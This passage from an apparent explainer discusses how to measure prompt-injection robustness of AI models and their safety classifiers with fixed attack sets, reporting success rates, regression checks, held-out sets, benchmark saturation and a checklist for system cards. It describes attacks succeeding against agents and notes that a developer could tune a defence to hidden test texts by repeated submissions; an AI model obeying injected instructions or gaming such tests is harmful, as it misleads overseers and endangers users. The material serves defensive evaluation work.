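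Anthropic's announcement includes a better example of paired reporting. In a separate study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command, and Auto Mode judged the same commands. Auto Mode blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed six that the testers had blocked, so it clearly did better on these commands.

### What fixed attack sets are good for

A fixed set is good for catching regressions, which are attacks that an earlier version of a system stopped and a new version lets through. The tester should compare the versions text by text, because the total can improve even when there are new failures. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Auto Mode's classifier with synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened it. On a private set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one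 had caught. If the old version had missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would fix about 60 of those failures and introduce about 18 new ones, which a developer would still want to examine despite the better total.

Fixed sets also make it easy to reject weak defences. If a filter fails on last year's public attacks, there is little reason to run an adaptive test. Passing proves much less, as Nasr and colleagues showed by breaking defences that had scored well on fixed attacks.

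Another use is comparing systems under equal conditions. *FrontierBreach*, a set of injection tests from the security company PromptArmor, compares 22 models on office tasks, all at medium reasoning effort. In its November 2026 results, attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon and 91.4% against Grok 4.5, a difference far too large to be chance. GPT-6 Astra (7.6% ± 3.8 points) and Claude Fable 5.2 (10.0% ± 4.2 points) are too close to rank from these figures.

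The margins may also be too narrow. Every score corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 210, and PromptArmor reports five runs per case, so the 210 may be 42 cases run five times each. If so, the published margins are about what you would get by treating all the runs as independent. If repeated runs of a case usually end the same way, the true margins could be about twice as wide.

Finally, a fixed set can estimate how well a system resists copied attacks, which many real attackers use because they are free. The set has to resemble the attacks in circulation, and the tester should weight each one by how often people use it. Suppose a service receives 900 copied attacks and 100 new ones each day, and its filter stops 98% of the copied ones and half of the new ones. Then 18 copied attacks and 50 new ones get through. The 98% helps predict how many copied attacks staff will have to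 deal with, but the fixed set doesn't measure the new attacks, which make up most of those that succeed.

### Keeping a set useful

Two scores are comparable only if the attack texts, judge and model settings are the same. Each release of an attack set therefore needs a version number and a list of changes, and reports of results should give that version along with the versions of the model, the filter and the surrounding software. A result can become outdated within weeks. For example, Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic reviewer after the Codex test, which could change the result.

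Keeping some of the attack examples private makes it harder for developers to train or tune on them. Apollo gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks to learn from and kept another for the second test. The classifier's overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure combines both sets. The result on the private set is better evidence of improvement on unfamiliar attacks, so testers should report it separately.

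Running private test texts through a developer's online service sends them to the developer's computers, so the tester needs an agreement on whether the developer may store them or train on them. A developer can also use the scores from repeated submissions to tune its defence to the texts without seeing them, so the tester should limit the number of submissions.

A test set needs renewal when its attacks almost never succeed against most current systems, because it can no longer distinguish good defences from poor ones. This happened to Agent Red Teaming (ART), a 19-scenario benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. hugobowne's summary *Prompt Injection Robustness* gives a single-attempt success rate of about 18% against Claude Opus 4.6. Against Claude Mythos Preview, the rate was only 0.1%, and it stayed close to zero even after 100 attempts.

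Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the company assessed prompt injections partly with a new benchmark. In July, Anthropic published results from Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which still showed differences between models. FrontierBreach is updated differently. PromptArmor builds its cases by taking ordinary work tasks from the existing benchmark GDPval and adding attacks based on ones its staff have found in practice, so it can produce new cases as attackers' methods change.

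When a new set of adversarial texts replaces an old one, the tester should run both on at least one unchanged system. If that system fails on 1% of the old set and 15% of the new one, the new set is harder, and a later model that fails on 10% of the new set may be an improvement. The old texts are still useful for catching regressions.

### A checklist for readers

These questions apply to a defence paper or a developer's safety report:

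1. Which model, version and safeguards did the test cover, and in what kind of task?
2. Did the attacker adapt to this defence, re-run a standard attack or replay stored texts?
3. What counted as a success, and who or what judged it?
4. How many different cases were there, and how many runs of each?
5. How many attempts does each success rate allow the attacker?
6. How often did the same attacks succeed without the defence?
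7. How much ordinary work could the system still do, with and without attacks?
8. Is the main figure an average, the rate for the best single attack, or the worst case per text?
9. Who chose the attacks, and could the developer have seen them beforehand?
10. Did the tester check that the attack could find a weakness known to exist?

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 is a good example to apply these questions to. According to The Decoder, it reports an attack success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios. For question 4, zero successes in 129 independent scenarios would give an upper bound of about 2.3% on the true rate, and a higher one if many scenarios use the same technique. Question 2 matters even more, because the zero is much stronger evidence if the attacker could revise each injection after watching Opus 5 respond than if the injections came from a search against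 an older model.

Under question 1, the result applies only to browsing. A month later, Rehberger's attacks targeted the same model in a coding agent. FrontierBreach, which used different tasks and settings, reports a 10.0% attack success rate against Opus 5.

The card also gives a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on the IPI benchmark, so question 5 matters here. If every attempt is equally likely to succeed, the single-attempt rate could be from 0.13%, if each success came on a different scenario, to 2.0%, if the attack succeeded on the same scenarios every time. Another developer's single-attempt rate of 1% could therefore be better or worse than this result.

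Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous model, scored 5.5% on the same measure, so that comparison is easier to interpret. The gaps between Opus 5 and two other Claude models, Mythos 5 (2.6%) and Fable 5 (2.8%), are much smaller. With 500 scenarios, 2.0% and 2.8% would be 10 and 14 successes, too close to rank the models with confidence.

The Decoder's headline suggested that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, a much broader claim than 129 scenarios can support. The summary of Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 makes a more limited claim, that Mythos 5.1 is the company's most robust model so far on the external IPI benchmark. A shared set of attacks can support that kind of comparison.
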